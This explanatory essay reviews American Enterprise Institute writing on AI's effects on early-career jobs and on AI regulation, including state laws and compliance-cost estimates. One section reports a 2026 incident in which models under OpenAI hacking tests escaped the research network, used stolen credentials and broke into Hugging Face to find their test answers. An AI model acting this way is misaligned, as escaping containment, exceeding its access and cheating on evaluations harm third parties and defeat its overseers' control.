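All this would require government to do much more than AEI's writing on regulation recommends. Orrell complains that the United States spends less on retraining and supporting displaced workers than any other OECD economy except Mexico. In August 2025 he also backed changing taxes that favour automation, a position close to Acemoglu and Johnson's. He can hold these views and still oppose strict AI rules, since paying for a worker's training doesn't restrict what a company may build. Not all his colleagues share his willingness to spend. In November 2026 AEI published a piece by Matt Weidinger accusing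 Democrats of using fear of AI to justify "costly government benefits". Weidinger was also criticising a plan for longer unemployment payments, which Orrell had not proposed, so the two disagree less than one would think from the headlines.

### Rinehart's claim that AI equalises skill

In *Gains, Frictions, and Skill Equalization*, Rinehart (2025) told Congress's Joint Economic Committee on 18 November 2025 that "generative AI is a skill equalizer". His main example was a study of 5,179 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, which let researchers compare agents who had it with those who did not yet have it. Agents with the assistant resolved 14% more issues an hour on average. The gap between weaker and stronger agents narrowed because novices and lower-skilled agents resolved about 34% more, while the output of experienced, highly skilled agents barely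 changed.

Other experiments found similar results. When 453 college-educated workers did writing tasks, those with ChatGPT finished about 40% faster and produced work that graders rated 18% better. Law students worked faster with GPT-4, and the weakest gained most. Among nearly 300 people writing short stories, the model's ideas helped the less creative writers most, although the stories became more alike. But Rinehart also reported a trial with students preparing for a debating competition, in which the most able students benefited most.

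His other counterexample was a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, yet afterwards believed it had made them 20% faster. Rinehart concluded that AI has limits "especially at the upper end of the skill distribution". The trial can't support that conclusion because it had no novices for comparison.

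It is also out of date, since the data came from February to June 2025. METR (2026), the research group that ran the trial, began a larger one that August, but many developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. METR judged the new data unreliable for this reason, since the experiment will understate AI's benefit if the developers who refuse are the ones it helps most. The blog post *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* quotes METR's view that developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026 than a year before, but METR has only very weak evidence of how much. The refusals do not prove a gain either, because the developers in the original trial badly misjudged their own speed.

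The equaliser argument has a larger gap. The experiments measure how well people perform once they have the job and the tool, but employers may respond to better novices by hiring fewer of them. If every novice resolves 34% more issues and the number of customers stays the same, the company needs about a quarter fewer novices. Rinehart's own testimony lists customer service among the occupations where young people's employment has declined, even though AI made novices in that job much more productive.

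### Automation or a clogged hiring process

The "Canaries" study found the decline in records from ADP, a large payroll company. Rinehart called the study arguably the strongest so far on AI and early-career workers. In the August 2025 version, which he cites, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 6% between late 2022 and July 2025, while employment of older workers rose 6–9%.

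Rinehart's preferred explanation is friction in hiring. Applying for a job used to take some effort, so an application was a sign of real interest. ChatGPT lets people send many applications and makes it easy for employers to post openings they may not be serious about filling. Experienced workers can still rely on portfolios, referrals and contacts, which new graduates often lack. As support, Rinehart reproduces economist Jack Meyer's chart of the Beveridge curve, the relationship between vacancies and unemployment. For recent graduates, the curve has shifted outward since 2021, so a given number of vacancies now goes with more unemployment.

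The chart is weak evidence for Rinehart's argument. Its later period starts almost two years before ChatGPT's release. Also, if employers are posting jobs they don't intend to fill, as Rinehart suggests, vacancies will rise even if matching is no worse, which makes the curve harder to interpret.

Better tests would focus on where the friction and automation theories make different predictions. If a flood of applications is the cause, junior hiring should fall at every employer recruiting for a given occupation, whether or not it uses AI, and graduates who arrive through referrals should do about as well as before. If AI is replacing junior work, the fall should be concentrated in firms that use AI and in tasks it can do alone, and a referral should not help much. An experiment could also limit the number of applications each person sends. If the friction theory is right, employers would then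 hire more beginners.

One study comes close to comparing firms that adopted AI with firms that did not. Lichtinger and Hosseini Maasoum, whose work AI World summarises, followed 62 million workers at 285,000 firms and counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for staff to integrate AI. Junior hiring at the adopters slowed sharply from the start of 2023, while senior employment kept growing. This suggests that AI is automating junior work, but adopters may differ from other firms in ways that also affect hiring. The slowdown also began suspiciously early, since only 3.7% of American businesses used AI to produce goods or services in September 2023, according to the Census Bureau figures in Rinehart's testimony.

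### What the newer data show

The latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2026) extends the records to June 2026 and finds no widespread job loss. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment rose about 6% across the sample and 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. For workers aged 22 to 25, however, it fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed group was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89 instead of 110, from a base of 100). By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025. The November 2025 version (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen 2025) reported 16%, but it used a different method, so that figure is not directly comparable.

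One result is hard to reconcile with the friction theory. The economists used records of how people use Anthropic's Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does the task from those where it mostly assists. Employment growth among the youngest workers was about 10 percentage points lower in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. Assistance had no such link to their employment, and among workers over 40 it was associated with slightly higher employment. A flood of applications would not obviously produce this pattern, unless the jobs AI can automate also attract the most generic applications. The result is also hard to square with the equaliser claim, because experienced workers are doing better than beginners when measured by employment rather than task performance.

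Some critics doubt that AI is responsible. Google economists blamed interest rates, as Fortune (2026) reported, but adjusting for them barely changes the estimate. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation has a larger effect, halving the gap between the most and least exposed from 18 points to 9. Something else, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, may have hurt educated young workers. Or AI may hurt graduates more because formal education teaches the kind of documented knowledge that AI reproduces well.

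The gap nearly vanishes in national data, which is a bigger reason for caution. From 2022 to 2024 it was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only 2 in the Census Bureau's American Community Survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The payroll sample overrepresents large firms and AI-exposed occupations. The economists say they have not estimated AI's causal effect.

French data make it less likely that the pattern is a quirk of one payroll company. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published on 8 October 2026, found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop at 75,000 contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29. Fewer contracts also ended, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively did not clearly differ from employment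 at other firms. Either friction or automation could produce these results. Remote work makes the cause harder to identify because jobs that people can do from home are also easier to automate, as Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) points out. Adjusting for remote work makes little difference in the ADP records, but other researchers, using online professional profiles, found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent AI effect.

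Orrell's forecast has held up in part. The gap persists when the Stanford economists exclude computer jobs, so programmers do look like an early case of a broader change. But he expected mid-level workers to lose their jobs, and so far experienced workers in exposed occupations have mostly kept theirs, while employers have hired fewer beginners. This is a problem for his remedies. Automation Adjustment Assistance would help people who have lost jobs, but a graduate who was never hired has no job loss to certify. Early education may build cooperation and adaptability, but the practical knowledge that seems to protect older workers comes largely from years of work, starting with a first job. Apart from the tax change he backed in August 2025, none of his proposals gives employers much reason to hire beginners.

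## The case against precautionary rules and state AI laws

AEI's technology writers have opposed many proposed AI laws that would restrict companies. Bronwyn Howell thinks regulators know too little to write good rules in advance. Pethokoukis and Kitchen warn that heavy regulation would slow American companies down, and Rinehart tries to estimate how many hours of paperwork the laws would require.

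### Howell's argument about unknown harms

Howell explained her view to Pethokoukis in *Regulating AI*, a podcast interview on 17 May 2024 (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024). She accepts that precaution works reasonably well for medicines. The people at risk are mostly those who take the drug, and testing shows roughly which doses are safe. The manufacturer also has contracts with the businesses that handle its product. A large language model is different because its developers can't list everything it might do, and if they release it openly, they can't control who builds on it. A regulator who demands proof of safety may therefore block useful products or guard against harms that would never happen.

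This argument depends on the distinction Howell (2024) draws between risk and uncertainty in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*. An insurer facing the risk of house fires knows what can go wrong and roughly how often. Under uncertainty, nobody has foreseen some of the possible outcomes, so a risk assessment will miss them. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) supports part of her case. It argues that policymakers designed many of their tools for predictive AI, such as software that scores loan applicants, and that some of the assumptions behind those tools don't hold for generative models. But it calls for different rules, whereas Howell would mostly wait to regulate.

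Her favourite example is the man who had to walk in front of early motor cars with a red flag. In *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (AEI, 2024), she says that regulators were thinking of runaway horses and so slowed a machine that was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and were unprepared for faster traffic when it disappeared. She expects AI rules to give the public the same false sense of security while targeting the problems of older software. But Britain's flag law dates from 1865, about twenty years before the petrol car, and Parliament wrote it for heavy steam engines. This weakens her example a little, because the trouble came from applying an old law to a new machine, which can also happen when courts apply existing law to AI.

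Howell also thinks reporting requirements favour large firms, since only they can afford the overhead. She suspects this suits European regulators, because a rich company can pay for any damage. Her objection is fair against a law like Colorado's original act but weaker against New York's, which exempts smaller developers.

For now, she would rely on consumer protection and liability law, and on developers' own interest in avoiding harm. In the longer term, she proposes insurance against unexpected damage and rules for particular uses of AI. But insurance is an odd remedy for uncertainty, because insurers set prices from past losses and can't easily price a harm that regulators can't anticipate.

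The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a related criticism of the precautionary principle. As Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Ethics* explains, he suspects that its supporters feel losses more strongly than gains, a tendency called loss aversion, and so notice the harm a technology might do but overlook the benefits a restriction would prevent. Howell likewise calls uncertainty "a two-sided thing". But the two sides are not equal when the harm is irreversible, because a delayed benefit usually still arrives, while no court can undo a mass-casualty attack or collect more in damages than a company can pay. Her preference for redress after the event is much more convincing for harms that money can repair.

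Pethokoukis raised another objection in the interview, that a disaster under light regulation could provoke a severe backlash and leave developers worse off than modest early rules would. Howell replied that early rules prevent a disaster only if regulators know what to guard against. This is a good answer for unforeseen harms, but several of the harms in the debate were already familiar.

### Counting incidents

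To support her case for waiting, Howell cited Stanford's AI Index, an annual statistical report, which counted 123 AI incidents in 2023. She called this an "infinitesimally small proportion" of all uses. The figure came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, and Reuel (2024), in *Responsible AI*, warned that earlier incidents may have gone unreported. The database includes accidents with self-driving cars and wrongful arrests after facial recognition, so in one respect it overstates the harm from chatbots. But it contains only cases that someone noticed and reported and an editor accepted, so dividing its count by all uses of AI does not give a rate of harm.

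The count has also risen. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reported 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023. That increase implies that the database's total for 2023 had grown from 123 to about 149 as editors added older cases. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) reported 362 incidents for 2025. A separate OECD monitor, which gathers cases automatically from news in many languages, counted 435 in January 2026 alone, so the number depends heavily on who is counting. These increases don't show that AI became more dangerous per use, because usage also grew and reporting improved.

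The bigger omission is what companies know but don't publish. California alleges that OpenAI told state investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of them (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026).

### The Hugging Face attack and developers' incentives

The most serious of these incidents occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing models' hacking ability. KQED reported that the models exploited an unknown software flaw and moved through OpenAI's research network until they reached a machine with internet access. With the help of stolen credentials, they then broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of the answers to their test. California says about 700 agents took part over two and a half days. Hugging Face found that they had accessed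 five customer datasets, so the known damage was limited.

Howell had argued that developers would take care because releasing something harmful is "not in their interest". OpenAI surely did not want this attack. But a company bears only part of the harm it causes, and it gains from moving fast, so its interest in safety can be real but too weak. In its defence, OpenAI argued that the case targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). If so, the incentives have been too weak at all of them.

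The attack supports some kinds of ex ante rule more than others. A law requiring testing before release would not have prevented it, because it happened during a test, but a rule about isolating dangerous tests might have. The comparison with medicines weakens Howell's argument here, since drug regulators also require companies to run their trials in controlled and supervised settings, as she notes in *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (AEI, 2024). This kind of harm was also already known, since Biden's order had listed automated cyberattacks and the evasion of human control among its concerns in 2023. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*.

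Bonta's suit, filed on 16 November 2026, takes the ex post route that Howell and Pethokoukis recommend. He filed only four months after the attack, under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance rules, both of which apply to businesses of any kind. The civil penalties are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. The court could count violations differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The most important remedy may be a court order to change how the company works, which would operate much like an ex ante rule for one company.

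The suit also exposes a weakness in relying on ex post law, because prosecutors need to know what happened. Smalley (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that Bonta alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information" and a few other documents. OpenAI has yet to answer these allegations at trial. Dixon and Frase noted in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the United States had no concerted policy for recording AI incidents. A duty to report them would be an ex ante rule, but it would make Howell's preferred system work better.

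### The Biden order and the EU AI Act

On the day Biden signed his order, Pethokoukis attacked it in a New York Post op-ed, *Biden threatens to stifle US tech innovation* (Pethokoukis, 2023). He called the fear that AI will take all our jobs "ahistorical" and the fear that it will kill us "science fiction". To him, the danger was a rush to regulate before anyone understood the harms. He objected to using the Defense Production Act to obtain companies' test results, and he predicted that agencies would turn voluntary guidelines into firm rules. He also feared that the Federal Trade Commission would use AI to pursue big technology companies, and that quick regulation would protect those same companies from newcomers. He said a federally funded research "moonshot" would be worth considering if safety was urgent.

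He described the order as a "wholesale abandonment" of the light regulation under which the American internet industry grew. He exaggerated, since companies had to file reports but didn't need permission. His prediction that requirements would harden was better. The Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, though it estimated that at most 15 companies would have to file them. The rule never took effect, so nobody can tell whether stricter controls would have followed.

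Some supporters of light regulation liked the order's reporting threshold. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the centre-right Foundation for American Innovation, wrote that "This *is* the light-touch approach", in a comment collected in *Reactions to the Executive Order*. He reasoned that a threshold based on computing power separates the few labs that may need special oversight from everyone else. International Policy Digest's *Biden’s AI Executive Order Will Actually Decrease Regulation in the Long Run* argued that better information and more expert staff would eventually let government regulate less, a plausible but untested claim.

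In his 2023 testimony, Kitchen criticized the EU's draft AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and places the heaviest duties on those it classes as high-risk. He called the draft "overly prescriptive" and said its costs would fall hardest on small companies. He also said allies with different rules would find it harder to use AI together in military operations. The act excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so any such effect would have to be indirect, through civilian companies that also supply armies.

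By January 2024 his criticism was harsher. Kitchen (2024) described the act as protectionism disguised as "digital sovereignty", meaning Europe's control over its own technology. He blamed the Biden administration for failing to defend American companies. But he also cited complaints from more than a hundred European technology leaders that the act would hurt their industry, which would make it a poor form of protection. In his 2023 testimony he had quoted a similar letter, whose signatories thought the act threatened European digital sovereignty.

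The complaints are better evidence that the law is burdensome, though the companies making them had an interest in weaker rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) doubts that regulation is Europe's main problem. It blames a lack of funding, divided national markets and dependence on foreign infrastructure, and warns that deregulation could remove democratic safeguards without fixing any of these problems. Both accounts can be partly true, because compliance is harder for a start-up that is short of money, and removing the rules won't provide that money.

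### How Rinehart estimates the cost of AI laws

Rinehart tried to quantify the burden in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), starting with official estimates for California's new privacy rules. State-commissioned economists estimated that a business would need 120 hours in its first year to assess the risks of its data processing. At a blended wage of $56.40 an hour, that is $6,768 per business, or $354 million if all 52,326 covered businesses had to comply. The economists averaged this with two scenarios in which fewer businesses had to comply and arrived at $207 million. Rinehart reasonably objects that if a rule covers everyone, the upper estimate should assume that everyone complies.

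He then asked three language models, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, to act as a compliance officer and estimate the hours. Claude's and Grok's estimates for the first year of risk assessments were 400 to 580 hours, at least three times the official figure, and ChatGPT's were 90 to 250. For the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, the estimates were 1,140 hours from Claude, 380 from Grok and 280 from ChatGPT. The official figure was 333, which Rinehart got by dividing the department's total of 5,000 hours among 15 companies. But 15 was the department's maximum, and with five companies the same total would be 1,000 hours each, close to Claude's estimate.

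Rinehart concludes that officials may be systematically underestimating the compliance burden. The models' estimates for the later years of California's rules are all higher than the official ones, but for the first year some are higher and others lower. More importantly, he had no record of the hours businesses actually spent, so he could not tell whether the models or the officials were closer. The study that inspired him simulated 1,052 real people using long interviews with them, but his compliance officers were invented and he had no interviews to give the models. He calls all the estimates "heroic" and treats the models as a "gut check", which seems about right.

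Rinehart's ten-year totals are also too high for the figures behind them. The official cost of the risk assessments was $207 million in the first year and $31 million to $62 million in each later year. That adds up to between $486 million and $765 million over ten years, before discounting, but Rinehart gives $4 billion to $7 billion. His totals for the rules on automated decisions, and for the models' estimates of risk-assessment costs, are also about ten times what their inputs imply. The estimates of hours are therefore a better guide than the ten-year totals. The same caution applies to *The Hidden Price Tag of California’s AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025), which used language models to estimate that another bill would cost each firm $2 million to $6 million over a decade.

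### The RAISE Act as a test case

Rinehart applied the method to New York's RAISE Act in June 2025. The models' estimates in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He described the first-year burden as roughly one full-time employee. At an assumed $100 an hour, it would cost $107,000 to $281,000. On these estimates, paperwork is a weak objection to the act, because even the higher figure is less than 0.06% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which the enacted law applies.

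The true cost could be much higher, because the estimate counts only staff time and excludes auditors' fees, product changes and the revenue lost if a release is late. It could also be lower. Assemblymember Alex Bores, the bill's author, argued that most AI companies already did much of what the bill required, and a company can reuse documents it prepares for California. The method also excludes any benefit from preventing accidents. Rinehart suggests that the wide range of answers shows how unpredictable the law would be, but it could equally show that the models' answers were guesses.

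The version of the bill that Rinehart analyzed would have barred companies from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk, but DLA Piper (2025) described a later amendment to remove that prohibition. Legislators also agreed to bring the act closer to California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), and Hochul signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that New York still requires incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. Rinehart's estimate of hours therefore applies to a bill that never took effect in that form, although the remaining differences between the states support his complaint about a patchwork.

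His more basic objection to the act was that it regulated models when the real danger lay in access to the materials for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. That is a serious argument about those weapons, because someone still has to build them, but it doesn't work for cyberattacks, which require little more than software and an internet connection.

### Colorado's costs and the case for narrow preemption

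In his November 2025 testimony, Rinehart used Colorado to show how costs grow. The state's analysts first said it could carry out its AI act within existing budgets, then, shortly before passage, raised their estimate to nearly $650,000 a year. The state budget director later put the cost at $2.5 million to $5 million, and Governor Polis thought it might reach $6 million. Connecticut's analysts estimated $3 million or more for a similar bill. These are costs to state governments, so they are weak evidence of what businesses would have paid, but they support his more general point that early official estimates can be badly wrong.

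Rinehart asked Congress to rely on existing law where possible, clarify it where necessary, and pass "narrow federal preemption" to stop states from adding conflicting rules. He left Congress to decide which state laws to preempt. He also suggested regulatory sandboxes, which let companies test products under relaxed rules.

This is difficult because the existing protections Rinehart lists include consumer protection, liability and insurance law, which in the United States are largely state law and already differ between states. A broad preemption law could weaken the protections he wants to rely on, and a carelessly written one could obstruct a case like California's against OpenAI. A narrow law would avoid this but leave much of the patchwork of state laws in place. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* argues from history that Congress has always settled such questions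 gradually, by displacing fairly narrow categories of state law after problems appeared. If so, Rinehart is right to want a narrow bill, but Congress may need to see which state laws cause problems before it can write one.

### How other think tanks divided

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute holds views close to those of AEI's technology writers. He also opposed Biden's order. The institute's *Applying the Precautionary Principle to AI Will Kill Tech Progress* reports his warning that more than 500 state bills could derail AI. He called California's SB 1047 especially bad.

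Scholars at the two institutes use one another's work, so their agreement is not independent. Pethokoukis relied on Thierer in his op-ed against the order, and Rinehart cites Thierer on whether existing law is adequate. In congressional testimony the following March, Thierer (2024) cited in a footnote another essay that Pethokoukis had published on the day of the order, "What's Really at Stake If We Get AI Regulation Wrong". The footnote is evidence that AEI's writing reached a congressional debate, but not that any legislator changed position.

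Other free-market groups were at least as hostile to regulation. In *Careful*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute objected even to the voluntary commitments that Biden had obtained from AI companies before the order. A Cato Institute paper on the opportunity costs of state and local AI rules urged governments to show more restraint. Solon, of the conservative Hudson Institute, complained of a "hodgepodge" of state rules in *Democrats Will Strangle AI with Woke Rules* and wanted Trump to act.

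Centrist institutions were more divided. CSIS's *The Biden Administration's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* treated the order as a substitute for laws that Congress had failed to pass, and raised the concern that understaffed agencies would struggle to carry it out. Pethokoukis feared that the same agencies would do too much. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024) shared some of AEI scholars' concerns in their Brookings paper, *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*. They argued that companies already invest too little in innovation and that overly strong rules would make this worse and reduce experimentation.

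Preemption divided the right. After the Senate rejected the moratorium, the Washington Examiner's *The high price of regulating AI* described a conflict between people who wanted uniform national rules to promote innovation and populists who distrusted federal preemption. Some free-market writers distrusted it too. The Daily Economy's *The Nationalization of AI Threatens Innovation and the American Mind* called the variety of state laws confusing but also "federalism working as intended", and argued that federal preemption followed by federal regulation would be worse. A company can leave a state with bad rules more easily than it can leave the country, and a mistake in a single national law would affect everyone. Rinehart answers that companies selling nationwide can't really avoid a large state's rules. That is true of California and New York, but much less so of a small state whose market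 a company could give up.
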